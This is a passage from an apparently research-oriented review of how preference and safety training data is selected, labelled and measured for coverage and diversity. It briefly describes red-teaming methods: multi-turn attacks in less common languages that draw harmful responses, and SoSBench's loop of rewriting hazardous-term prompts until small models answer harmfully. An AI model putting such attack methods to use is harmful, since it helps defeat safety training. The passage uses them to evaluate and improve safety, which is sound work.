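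Noise still wastes much of the budget. For closely matched responses, a label with noise level $\varepsilon$ carries only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information as a clean one. This is 64% at a noise level of 10% and 16% at 30%, so 1,000 pairs with 30% of their labels flipped are worth about 160 clean pairs. Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong, but in their own figures, reward models at 30% kept only 78.9% to 95.4% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. With the largest of these losses, a reward model with a peak accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

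In the earlier worked example, if the four types of scenario are independent and equally common, flipping 30% of the labels in the balanced Set B raises its average variance from 0.016 to 0.1. That is still only a third of the 0.301 for Set A, which has clean labels but uneven coverage. If all four types share one feature, the noisy Set B has a variance of 0.025, about six times that of the clean Set A. So whether to pay for better labels or for more even coverage depends on how much the scenarios have in common.

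Real errors are often systematic, which strengthens the case for checking entries. If all the labellers believe that a certain fraudulent scheme is legal, they will make the same mistake in every pair about it. More such pairs only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

### Improving one part of the data at a time

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, held the number of pairs at 14,000 and changed the data in steps. The name stands for annotations, instructions and response pairs. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO, using responses from a pool of 17 open models and labels from a larger Llama model that scored responses from 0 to 9. Before this training, the model averaged 34.03 on five benchmarks of chat, reasoning and related skills. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

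| Change to the preference data | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | – |
| Score each response separately instead of comparing two at once | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Use pairs with a moderate gap in score | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Use pairs with higher-scoring responses | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Pair the model's own responses with those of other models | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Choose prompts on which different models score similarly | 45.68 | 1.07 |

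Better labels and response pairs accounted for 4.24 points of the 5.31-point gain. He and colleagues chose prompts only in the last step, and even then they didn't try to widen the range of topics. They added the changes in only one order, so the table doesn't show how much choosing prompts would have contributed if it had come first.

Their separate tests show how much a pair's construction can matter. Pairs with a score gap of two or three points beat pairs with a gap of one by 1.29 points on average and pairs with a gap of four or more by 5.42. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' claim that extreme contrasts are a poor use of data. Pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 beat those whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.

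In another test, He and colleagues kept the same proportion of the model's own responses and other models' responses, but changed which ones they marked as better. When they marked a mixture of the two as better, the model averaged 29.39 on three benchmarks. When every preferred response came from another model and every rejected one from the model itself, the average fell to 15.88, below the model's score of 16.87 before DPO. They suggest that this training taught the model to suppress its own outputs in general. Adding more scenarios in the same format would probably not have prevented that.

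### Easy pairs, hard pairs and disputed labels

If some pairs teach more than others, a developer could keep only those that teach the most. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) select pairs whose two responses are hard to tell apart. They use a DPO-trained model to compute the implicit reward of each response, with the formula from the background section. The gap is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. They train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap, again because DPO makes only small updates on pairs with a wide gap.

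Qi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs. They compared it with several others, including DiverseEvol, which chooses examples that are as dissimilar as possible. The selections were the same size, so the experiment compares choosing by difficulty with choosing by diversity. Small-gap pairs produced a more accurate reward model on all four datasets, with overall RewardBench scores of 70.6% to 75.9%, against 69.5% to 74.9% for DiverseEvol. They also produced a better language model in all four comparisons when used for DPO training. On three of the four datasets, the language model trained on the DiverseEvol selection had a lower length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score than one trained on a random tenth of the data. This is probably the best evidence here against choosing data by diversity, although DiverseEvol was designed for demonstrations and may be a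 poor way of finding varied preference pairs.

Selecting pairs with small gaps risks including mislabeled ones. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they first select any pairs for which the selecting model prefers the rejected response. Some of these are hard cases, but others may have the wrong label. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite, keeping pairs with a large difference in reward. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, but less than half of the time in the fifth with the smallest.

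Lin and colleagues also offer a less convincing theoretical argument. They show that the error from using a single label in place of the true probability is a product of two factors. One shrinks as the difference in reward grows, but the other is the average squared difference in reward, which grows. The product is zero for a dataset of exact ties, so the formula doesn't show that larger differences are always better.

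A plausible compromise is that close pairs are worth paying for only when their labels are reliable. This fits Shen, Sun and Ton's experiment, in which closely matched pairs were the most useful, because existing reward models supplied consistent labels. The compromise doesn't explain everything, since Qi and colleagues also did well on SHP, a dataset with human labels.

Researchers disagree about variance in a similar way. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, favour prompts for which some of a model's responses are much better than others. They sample several responses to a prompt, estimate the probability that each would beat each of the others, and take the variance $V$ of these probabilities. They prove that the size of the DPO update from a prompt $x$ is at most

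$$C(x)\,V(x)^{1/3},$$

where $C(x)$ depends on the model and the length of its responses. Prompts with almost no variance therefore can't change the model much. The bound does not guarantee that high-variance prompts will change it for the better, so that is a question for experiments.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance. It won 37.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for the same model trained on the whole dataset. After correction for length, the gap was larger, at 34.3% against 32.5%. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them.

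*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) favours prompts with low variance, as He and colleagues did. It divides UltraFeedback into a third with the most variable responses, a third with good, consistent responses and a third with poor, consistent ones. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, a Llama-3-8B model trained on the good, consistent third won 25.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 17.5% for the full dataset. The poor but equally consistent third gave only 5.2%, and the most variable third 4.2%. So most of the advantage seems to come from good responses, and little from low variance itself. With DPO, the good third roughly matched the full dataset for Llama-3-8B, but for Mistral-7B it did slightly worse on AlpacaEval than a random third.

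The studies also measure different kinds of variation. Guo and colleagues measure how much one model's responses to a prompt vary, and their example of a useless prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets nearly the same response every time. He and colleagues measure how much responses vary between models, where a high value may mean that one model failed completely. Both studies could be right if the best prompts produce moderate variation, but nobody has tested the two measures on the same data.

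### Filtering five public datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used several of these signals together. They had a language model label each entry in five public preference datasets by task, difficulty and prompt quality. A separate reward model scored the responses, and in four of the datasets its scores matched the original preferences in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's errors, but the figure suggests that wrong or arbitrary labels are common.

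The researchers first kept pairs with a good prompt, a preferred response with a high score, and a label that the reward model agreed with. After removing duplicates they had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. They then added 17,000 pairs, mainly to strengthen mathematics and code, and another 3,000 about reasoning and requests for information. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. These are the average scores on 14 benchmarks for the two main models:

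| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Filtered for quality, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With 17,000 pairs added back | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraMix also had a higher average than TuluDPO on six other models. Removing about 100,000 pairs without lowering the average is good evidence that many entries in TuluDPO taught the models little. But filtering for quality alone produced only about a tenth of Llama's total gain and just over a third of Qwen's. The rest came after Djuhera and colleagues noticed that the filter had removed too many examples of some tasks, and restored some of them. For the last 3,000 pairs, they even accepted prompts of average quality.

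UltraMix does not isolate the effect of entry quality, because its mix of tasks changed too. It isn't clear by how much, because the researchers' breakdowns differ. In one, the first filter reduced the share of requests for information from 48.6% to 28.5%, and in another, from 38.3% to 31.4%. The added pairs also made the dataset larger. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary coverage and response quality in the same experiment while holding size fixed.

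### How much of this applies to safety

Defenders of coverage can reply that most of these experiments tested helpfulness. The usual benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, measure whether a model gives good answers to ordinary requests. The study by He and colleagues included no safety benchmark. Djuhera and colleagues labelled every entry for safety but left those labels out of their recipe, because earlier work had found little relation between safety labels and benchmark performance. A weak relation is unsurprising if the benchmarks contain few dangerous requests. A filter could remove every example about self-harm from a dataset without lowering scores on such benchmarks.

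There are exceptions. Song and colleagues found that harmlessness scores improved with more responses, and Lin and colleagues chose a safety task for their experiments. The result from Qi and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the coverage view. On the safety part of RewardBench, reward models trained on their small-gap tenth beat those trained on the full data for all four datasets, with accuracies of 76.3% to 84.5% against 74.2% to 80.8%. However, this measures whether a reward model can rank two given responses, not the attack success rate of a language model trained with that reward model or how the language model behaves in an unfamiliar scenario. Anthropic's work on rewriting responses, discussed later, bears more directly on that question.

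Another reply is that these methods choose from pools that are already broad. A tenth of UltraFeedback still contains some 6,000 prompts. If a scenario has 600 pairs, a random tenth will include about 60 of them, which may be plenty, but if it has only six, there is about an even chance that none will be included. Losing them would hardly change average scores, yet people who want broad safety data are worried about rare scenarios like this. The experiments show that a developer can discard most of a broad dataset and keep its average performance, but not that a narrow dataset would have been enough to begin with.

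Measures of what an entry teaches also can't identify a scenario with no entries, and they can undervalue one in which a model always fails. Suppose a model helps with a certain kind of fraud every time anyone asks. Its responses will all be about equally bad, so their quality will have almost no variance, and Guo and colleagues' method would rank the prompt near the bottom. Yet the prompt could be very useful if the developer paired one of those responses with a good refusal from another source, because the model never produces such a refusal itself.

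## Measuring coverage with a list of scenario types

A developer has to decide which scenarios a dataset should contain before they can notice that one is missing. Publishers often call a dataset diverse without taking this step. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators had presented them as diverse. Only 52.9% came with an explicit reason for wanting diverse data, and some creators assumed that a large dataset would be diverse. The review ends in 2022, but developers have made similar claims since. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, built safety data for its MiniMax-01 models from prompts written for particular harm categories, real questions from the web, and variations produced by an early version of the model. It called the resulting set of scenarios comprehensive but gave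 no figure for its breadth.

*We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (Nguyen and Ploeger, 2025) makes the same complaint about language data in general. Both papers recommend measurement theory, which social scientists developed for things they can't observe directly, such as personality or self-esteem. Researchers first define the concept, then choose something observable to stand for it, and finally test whether the resulting numbers are reliable and valid.

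### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. If two people sort the same 500 safety prompts by type of harm and often disagree, the number of prompts counted as fraud depends on who sorted them. A developer who sorts prompts with a language model can test its reliability by running it again with reworded instructions.

One way to check a measure's validity is to see whether it covers the whole concept it is supposed to capture. This is called content validity. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) discusses a careful test of AI agents in Swahili, to which Kenya's AI safety institute contributed. The test covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information, so using it to measure safety in Swahili overall would miss hate speech, self-harm and every other harm on the list the paper uses.

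Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree. If two teams independently draw up harm lists, both lists should rank a group of safety datasets similarly by coverage. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't track things unrelated to the concept. If a dataset's coverage score rises when somebody makes the responses longer, the score partly measures length. Concurrent validity means that a measure can separate datasets already known to differ. If a developer replaces all the self-harm and fraud prompts in a broad dataset with extra prompts about hacking, the dataset's coverage score should fall.

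Zhao and colleagues also warn against using a model's performance as proof that its training data is diverse. For 48.5% of the datasets they reviewed, the evaluation included the performance of a new model. But a model may do well because it has learned a shortcut. If nearly all the harmful prompts in a safety dataset begin with "how do I", the model may learn to refuse that phrase and then do well on any test that uses it. Better responses or cleaner labels could also improve a model without any change in the scenarios. And if good performance counted as evidence of coverage, the claim that coverage improves performance would be true by definition. To test that claim, researchers have to measure coverage from the data alone.

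### Choosing features and labelling entries

A developer making a list of scenario types first chooses the features that distinguish one scenario from another. In safety data, these might be the type of harm, the user's intent, the framing (such as a direct question or a role-play), the setting, the tools available to the model and the number of turns in the conversation. A feature is worth including if it affects which response is better, or if models are known to behave differently when it varies.

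Intent is an example of the former. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that screens text for harmful content. Its training data includes harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. The number of turns is an example of the latter. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), cited by Onuoha and colleagues, found that translating a harmful request into a less common language no longer worked well as a single-turn attack. Multi-turn conversations in the same languages still drew harmful responses about 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. A dataset of single questions could cover every type of harm and still miss this problem.

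The developer also has to decide how finely to divide each feature. *Opir* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, uses a taxonomy with three levels of 16, 126 and 854 labels. Some labels cover harmless subjects that may look dangerous, such as defensive cybersecurity, so a developer can also use the list to look for gaps that might cause over-refusal.

The next step is to label every entry, by hand or with a model. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did much of this by hand for a set of test prompts for image generators. They classified each prompt by one of five ways an image can support harm, such as fabricating evidence, and one of ten risk domains. Five reviewers independently checked whether both labels fitted and whether the prompt was clear and had a harmful purpose. A prompt stayed only if at least four of them approved it on every point.

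Labeling entries with a language model is much cheaper than having people do it. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) has a language model write short tags for the intentions behind each instruction, then uses further prompts to check whether the tags are accurate and consistent. A model may make the same mistake when labeling an entry and checking the label, so people should still label a random sample.

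Raw agreement can be misleading here. Suppose that 91% of a dataset concerns cybercrime and nine other types of harm make up 1% each. Two labellers who assigned types at random in these proportions would agree about 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the labellers agree on 90% of entries, kappa is only about 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels for the rare types might be quite poor.

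### From labels to a score

Suppose two datasets have 1,000 entries each. The uneven set has 910 entries on cybercrime and 10 on each of nine other types of harm, and the even set has 100 on each of the ten types. The simplest coverage score is the share of types with at least one entry, which is 100% for both.

Entropy also takes balance into account. If $p_i$ is the share of entries that belong to type $i$, the entropy is

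$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all the entries belong to one type and highest when they are spread evenly across the types. It is 0.50 for the uneven set and 2.30 for the even set. These values are hard to interpret, so we can use the exponential, $e^H$, which is the effective number of scenarios. This is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy, and it is about 1.65 for the uneven set and exactly 10 for the even one.

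Ecologists distinguish the number of species (richness), how evenly individuals are spread among them (evenness) and sometimes how different the species are from one another (disparity). Nguyen and Ploeger recommend the same distinctions for text. The share of types covered measures richness, and the effective number combines richness with evenness. Neither measures disparity, so credit card fraud and insurance fraud count as two types, just as fraud and self-harm do.

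Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide enough detail in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* to calculate the effective number for a real dataset. They had a language model sort the prompts of a safety dataset with about 11,000 preference pairs into eleven harm categories and a category for everything else. The effective number of categories is about 7.1 out of 12 for these training prompts and about 9.1 for the three sets of harmful prompts they used as tests. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts made up 39% of the test prompts in total.

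Kumar and colleagues then used DPO to train three models of eight to nine billion parameters on this data, starting from versions without safety training. The models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts from the thinly covered categories and 16.5% of the others. This gap fits the coverage view, but some individual categories do not. The models never gave a harmful response about child sexual abuse, which made up only 0.9% of the training prompts, but they did so 21.6% of the time for illegal activity, which made up 26.1%. Some categories may have had harder test prompts, or the models may have learned about some harms in pretraining. The researchers also lowered the rate for the thinly covered categories to 7.5% by changing the training method, presenting the pairs in order of difficulty and updating DPO's reference model between stages.

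### Weighting by use and by severity

The effective number treats all types as equally important. A developer who disagrees can choose a target share $t_i$ for each type and calculate how closely the dataset matches it:

$$M = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{t_i}\Big).$$

The score is 1 when the dataset exactly matches the target mix. With equal targets, it is the effective number divided by the number of types, so it extends the earlier score.

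Suppose users ask about the ten types in the uneven set's own proportions. If the developer cares only about frequency of use, those proportions are the target. To allow for severity, the developer can multiply each type's frequency by the harm that a mistake would do, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The two datasets then score as follows:

| Target | Uneven set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
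| Equal weight for every type | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Frequency of use | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Use times severity, with mistakes in rare types 10 times as harmful | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Use times severity, with mistakes in rare types 91 times as harmful | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The ranking depends on use and severity, as in the earlier worked example. When the severity weights differ by about a factor of ten, the two datasets are almost tied. These weights can't be calculated, and people could reasonably disagree about them by more than a factor of ten, so a publisher who reports a weighted score needs to report the weights too. The square-root rule from the linear model would make the target proportional to the square root of these weights.

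### Pairs of features

A dataset can cover every value of every feature and still leave out important combinations. Suppose all the fraud prompts in a dataset are single questions and all the self-harm prompts are long conversations. Counting harms and formats separately would show that the dataset contains both harms and both formats, but not that it lacks long conversations about fraud.

Onuoha and colleagues found gaps like this when they audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, treating each language within a dataset separately. A collection advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages, checked by one person. The researchers found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Counting languages and harms separately would not have revealed these empty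 combinations.

A dataset can rarely cover every combination of feature values. With 12 types of harm, 3 intents, 4 framings, 5 settings, 4 sets of tools and 3 ranges of conversation length, there are 8,640 combinations, and 1,000 entries could include at most 12% of them. But there are only 371 pairs of values from different features, and each entry covers 15 of them. So 1,000 entries could cover every pair several times, though they might still miss an important combination of values from three features.

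Zhu and colleagues planned their test set around 50 pairs, each combining one of five functions with one of ten domains. An automated planner looked for gaps among the pairs and compared new scenarios with existing ones. The researchers instructed it not to force a pair just to even out the counts. Some pairs make little sense, and a developer should remove those from the list before calculating the share of pairs covered.

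### Estimating what nobody has seen

None of these scores says how many types of request have yet to turn up. Good-Turing estimation, a statistical method from 1953, gives an indirect answer. If $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample of $n$ entries, the estimated probability that the next entry belongs to an unseen type is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This works because removing one entry from the sample leaves its type missing from the rest only if that type appeared once. The share of entries whose type appears only once is therefore a good estimate of how often a new entry brings a new type.

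The Good-Turing estimate can be checked in the simple case where all $K$ types are equally common. The expected number of types still unseen after $n$ random draws is then $K(1-1/K)^n$, according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a text on statistics. With 854 types, as at the finest level of the Opir taxonomy, and 1,000 randomly drawn entries, about 265 types would be missing, and they would account for 31% of future entries. About 310 types would appear exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would also be 31%.

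The method assumes that the entries are independent draws from the same source as future requests. Alignment datasets often violate this assumption because their makers fill quotas. A developer who writes two entries for every type on a list will get an estimate of zero, however many types the list omits. The method is better suited to a random sample of real requests, labelled in enough detail for new types to show up.

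One example may not be enough to teach a model what to do. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the idea to types with fewer than some minimum number of examples. Its measure is the share of expected use that falls on these types, and a second version weights each type by risk. With a minimum of 50 entries, the uneven set has too few examples for 9% of use if use follows the set's own proportions, and for 90% if all types are equally common in use. The even set has enough examples of all ten types in both cases. Pal and colleagues tested their measure on movement sensors and hospital records, not on language models, so the right minimum for alignment data is unknown.

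### Sampling to fill gaps

A list also shows a developer which scenarios to add. Nguyen and Ploeger point out that the average similarity between entries may show that a dataset is narrow, but not what is missing. In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a list to decide which prompts to write next for a test of dangerous scientific requests in six subjects.

Their list contained hazardous terms from regulations and standards, such as the names of explosives, along with synonyms and chemical formulas. They put these terms into request templates to make an initial set of prompts. Three small language models answered each prompt, and a safety classifier judged the answers. A prompt's score was the number of models that gave a harmful answer, from 0 to 3, and a term's coverage level was the highest score among its prompts.

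In each round, the algorithm drew terms at random from those with a coverage level below 3. For each term, it picked an existing prompt with probability proportional to its score plus one, so that prompts with a score of 0 could still be picked. For example, if a term had two prompts with scores of 0 and 2, the algorithm would pick the first 25% of the time and the second 75% of the time. A language model then wrote a new version of the chosen prompt, keeping the scientific term, and the three small models answered it. A term left the pool once one of its prompts had drawn harmful answers from all three models, so later rounds focused on terms that still lacked such a prompt.

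Jiang and colleagues selected 500 prompts for each subject. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, broke the safety policy on 50.3% of all prompts, but this varied from 31.4% of chemistry prompts to 85.0% of pharmacology prompts. A test set with mostly chemistry prompts would have made the model look much safer.

However, this procedure counts a term as covered once a single prompt for it defeats three weak models, so a covered term may appear in only one kind of request. The final prompts are also spread unevenly across broader risk categories. The researchers accepted this because some combinations, such as chemistry and sexual content, would be contrived. A developer building training data this way would need a different criterion for coverage, such as several good responses for each type of scenario.

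### How the list affects the score

A harm list reflects its authors' views about which harms matter and how to divide them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful prompts and attacks, presents 14 categories for balancing its training data and acknowledges that they reflect one deployment policy. Its test categories include extremism, copyright infringement and military conflict, which have no training category. Comparing datasets that use different lists requires further judgements. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, maps the categories of several datasets to those of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Categories that don't fit go into one of two groups called "Others", one for harmful material and one for harmless material. The harmless group includes microaggressions, which are a harm category in one of the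 source datasets.

The level of detail can matter even more. Suppose a new list divides cybercrime into 91 subtypes and leaves the other nine types alone. If the cybercrime entries are spread as evenly as possible over the subtypes, the effective number rises from 1.65 to 100 for the uneven set and from 10 to about 16 for the even set. The uneven set now ranks higher, although neither dataset has changed.

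Published taxonomies divide some categories more finely than others. Opir's has 177 of its most detailed labels under biological, medical and environmental harm and 30 under child safety. If every label had equal weight, the first category would count almost six times as much as the second, which may not have been intended. But coarse lists have problems too. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues for detail when a model writes the training data, because a broad instruction tends to produce the same few typical examples. A developer can use a detailed list to generate data and a separate list, fixed in advance, to compare datasets. Publishing scores at two or three levels of detail would show whether the datasets' ranking depends on the level.

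Labelling errors also tend to make a narrow dataset look broader. If 10% of labels in the uneven set change at random to one of the other types, its effective number rises from 1.65 to about 2.4. Each rare type then appears to have about 20 entries, more than half of them mislabelled. A type with no entries would appear to have about 11. Somebody should therefore read the entries labelled as a rare and dangerous scenario before accepting that the dataset covers it.

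A single score can also hide the loss of such a scenario. If a dataset covers 100 equally common types and a developer removes every entry about self-harm, one of those types, the effective number falls only from 100 to 99. Even a score that compares the dataset with a sensible target can miss a serious shortage. Measured against the mix of harm categories in their test prompts, the training data of Kumar and colleagues scores 0.81 out of 1, but malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. For scenarios where one mistake could be very harmful, a minimum number of checked entries is a better safeguard than any average.

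Even a correct label on a prompt gives no information about the response. When Kumar and colleagues examined SafeRLHF, they found that 82.2% of the responses marked as better were themselves unsafe, because the mark only compares a response with the other one in its pair. They kept about 11,000 of nearly 93,000 pairs from SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, whereas a count by harm type would have included every pair. Such a count also doesn't show how much the entries within a type differ, or whether the model treats two types as the same situation. These limitations are the main argument for measuring diversity with embeddings or with a model's internal activity.

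## Measuring diversity with embeddings and model activations

An embedding-based measure calculates a diversity score from the distances between the entries' embeddings. Researchers can use it to score a very large dataset without listing scenario types or labelling any entries. However, the score depends on which texts the embedding model places close together, and two texts can be close even though a safe model should answer them very differently.

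Most of these measures start from cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine distance is $d = 1 - s$.

### Turning distances into a score

The simplest score for a dataset of $n$ entries is the mean distance between all pairs of entries:

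$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Mean pairwise distance can be higher for a dataset with duplicates than for one without them. For example, four points spaced evenly on a line from 0 to 1 have a mean distance of 0.56. Two identical entries at 0 and two at 1 have a mean distance of 0.67, although only two of the four entries are different.

The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this mistake by comparing each entry only with the one most like it:

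$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \min_{j \neq i} d(x_i, x_j).$$

It is 0.33 for the evenly spaced points and 0 for the copies. But it is also 0 for any dataset in which every entry appears twice, whether there are five different entries or five thousand.

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It needs a larger pool of entries $P$, from which the dataset $X$ usually comes. For every entry in the pool, it finds the most similar entry in the dataset and adds up these similarities:

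$$\sum_{p \in P} \max_{x \in X} s(p, x).$$

A high score means that most of the pool has a close representative in the dataset. A scenario missing from both the dataset and the pool can't lower the score.

Cluster entropy also needs a pool. An algorithm groups the pool's embeddings into clusters, and the score is the entropy of the distribution of the dataset's entries across those clusters, calculated as for labelled types. The clusters replace a taxonomy, but nobody chose them for their relevance to safety, and the number of clusters is fairly arbitrary.

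The last two measures use the matrix $K$ of similarities between all pairs of entries, which has ones on its diagonal. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* proposes the log-determinant distance, which compares a dataset with a maximally diverse reference. If the reference entries are all unrelated, their log determinant is zero, so in the simplest version the distance is

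$$-\log \det K.$$

A lower distance means a more diverse dataset. For two entries with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, so the distance is 0.29 when $s$ is 0.5 and 3.9 when $s$ is 0.99. A single exact copy makes the distance infinite, however varied the other entries are.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) treats the eigenvalues of $K/n$ as shares, which is possible because they are non-negative and add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

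$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The result is an effective number of different entries. It ranges from 1, when all the entries are identical, to $n$, when they are all unrelated. Suppose four entries form two identical pairs, with similarity $s$ between the pairs. The eigenvalues of $K/4$ are $(1+s)/2$, $(1-s)/2$, 0 and 0. If the pairs are unrelated ($s = 0$), the non-zero eigenvalues are both 0.5 and the score is 2, the number of distinct entries. If $s$ is 0.5, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score falls to about 1.75.

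The Vendi score therefore generalises the effective number of scenarios. If entries of the same type were identical and entries of different types unrelated, the uneven and even sets from the last section would score 1.65 and 10, as before. With real embeddings, the score also depends on how much the types differ from one another.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds of entry. The ordinary score is order 1. The uneven set scores about 3.4 at order 0.5 and about 1.2 at order 2. Low orders suit anyone who cares about rare scenarios, but they also give more weight to rare, low-quality entries.

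### The NovelSum study

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores like these predict how good a trained model will be. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 entries each from about 396,000 demonstrations in three public collections. They chose some entries at random and others by rules that favour distant entries or an even spread over clusters. A few datasets came from a single collection. Another 24 each contained between 1 and 5,000 different entries, copied until there were 10,000.

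The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset, tested the results on MT-bench and AlpacaEval, put the two scores on a common scale, and added them. For each of 11 existing diversity measures, they averaged two correlations with performance: Pearson's, which measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and Spearman's, which uses only the rankings. They repeated the experiments with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets. They used each model's own embeddings in its experiments.

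| Measure | Correlation, LLaMA-3-8B | Correlation, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Radius (spread along each dimension) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster inertia (spread within clusters) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Mean pairwise distance, Euclidean | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Mean pairwise distance, cosine | 0.76 | 0.51 |
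| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant distance | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Share of distinct words, adjusted for length | −0.30 | −0.31 |

The two vocabulary measures failed because nearly all the datasets used a wide range of words. Even one entry copied 10,000 times scored well, since both measures calculate variety within each entry and then average across entries.

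Mean pairwise distance barely changed when entries were copied. In the LLaMA embeddings, 100 entries copied 100 times each had a mean cosine distance of 0.634, the same as 10,000 different entries drawn at random, although the model trained on the copies performed far worse. Nearest-neighbour distance was so sensitive to copying that it did not separate small amounts from large ones. It was 0.001 both for 5,000 entries copied twice and for 50 entries copied 200 times. The distance-based measures also gave too low a score to datasets that followed the overall distribution of the pool, including those that spread their entries evenly over its clusters.

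Facility location and cluster entropy undervalued datasets of unusual entries. Models did well when trained on datasets made up of the entries with the greatest total distance from all the others. But facility location ranked these datasets below one of 50 entries copied 200 times, and cluster entropy ranked them about level with one of 100 entries copied 100 times.

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to avoid both kinds of error. With the settings they chose, it is

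$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\, \sqrt{\sigma(x_j)}\; d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $\pi_i(j)$ is the rank of entry $j$ among the neighbours of entry $i$, so the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, the second nearest 1/2 and the tenth 1/10. In a dataset of 10,000 entries, the nearest hundred neighbours carry 53% of the total weight, compared with 1% in a plain average. This is enough to correct the ranking in the example of points on a line, where the evenly spaced points now score 0.86 per entry and the copies 0.83, leaving out the density factor $\sigma$.

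The density factor is inversely related to the distance from an entry to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool. It increases distances in crowded regions, on the theory that subjects such as mathematics and code pack much different information into similar-looking text. This may be the wrong correction for safety data. If people have written little about a dangerous scenario, its entries lie in a sparse region, and distances to them count for less. An entry whose ten nearest neighbours are four times as far away as usual has half the usual factor.

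### How much the 0.97 proves

The correlation is impressive, but the experiment's design helped to produce it. Nearly half of the 53 datasets contained copied entries, which widened the range to between one and 10,000 distinct entries. A developer choosing between two real datasets rarely faces such a large difference. Five of the selection methods, including random choice, drew distinct entries from the full pool. Across the published averages for these five methods, the Pearson correlation between NovelSum and performance is about 0.8 for both LLaMA and Qwen. Plain mean cosine distance gives about −0.1 for LLaMA but 0.8 for Qwen. Five points are weak evidence, but they suggest that NovelSum's advantage is less certain for the kinds of datasets people publish.

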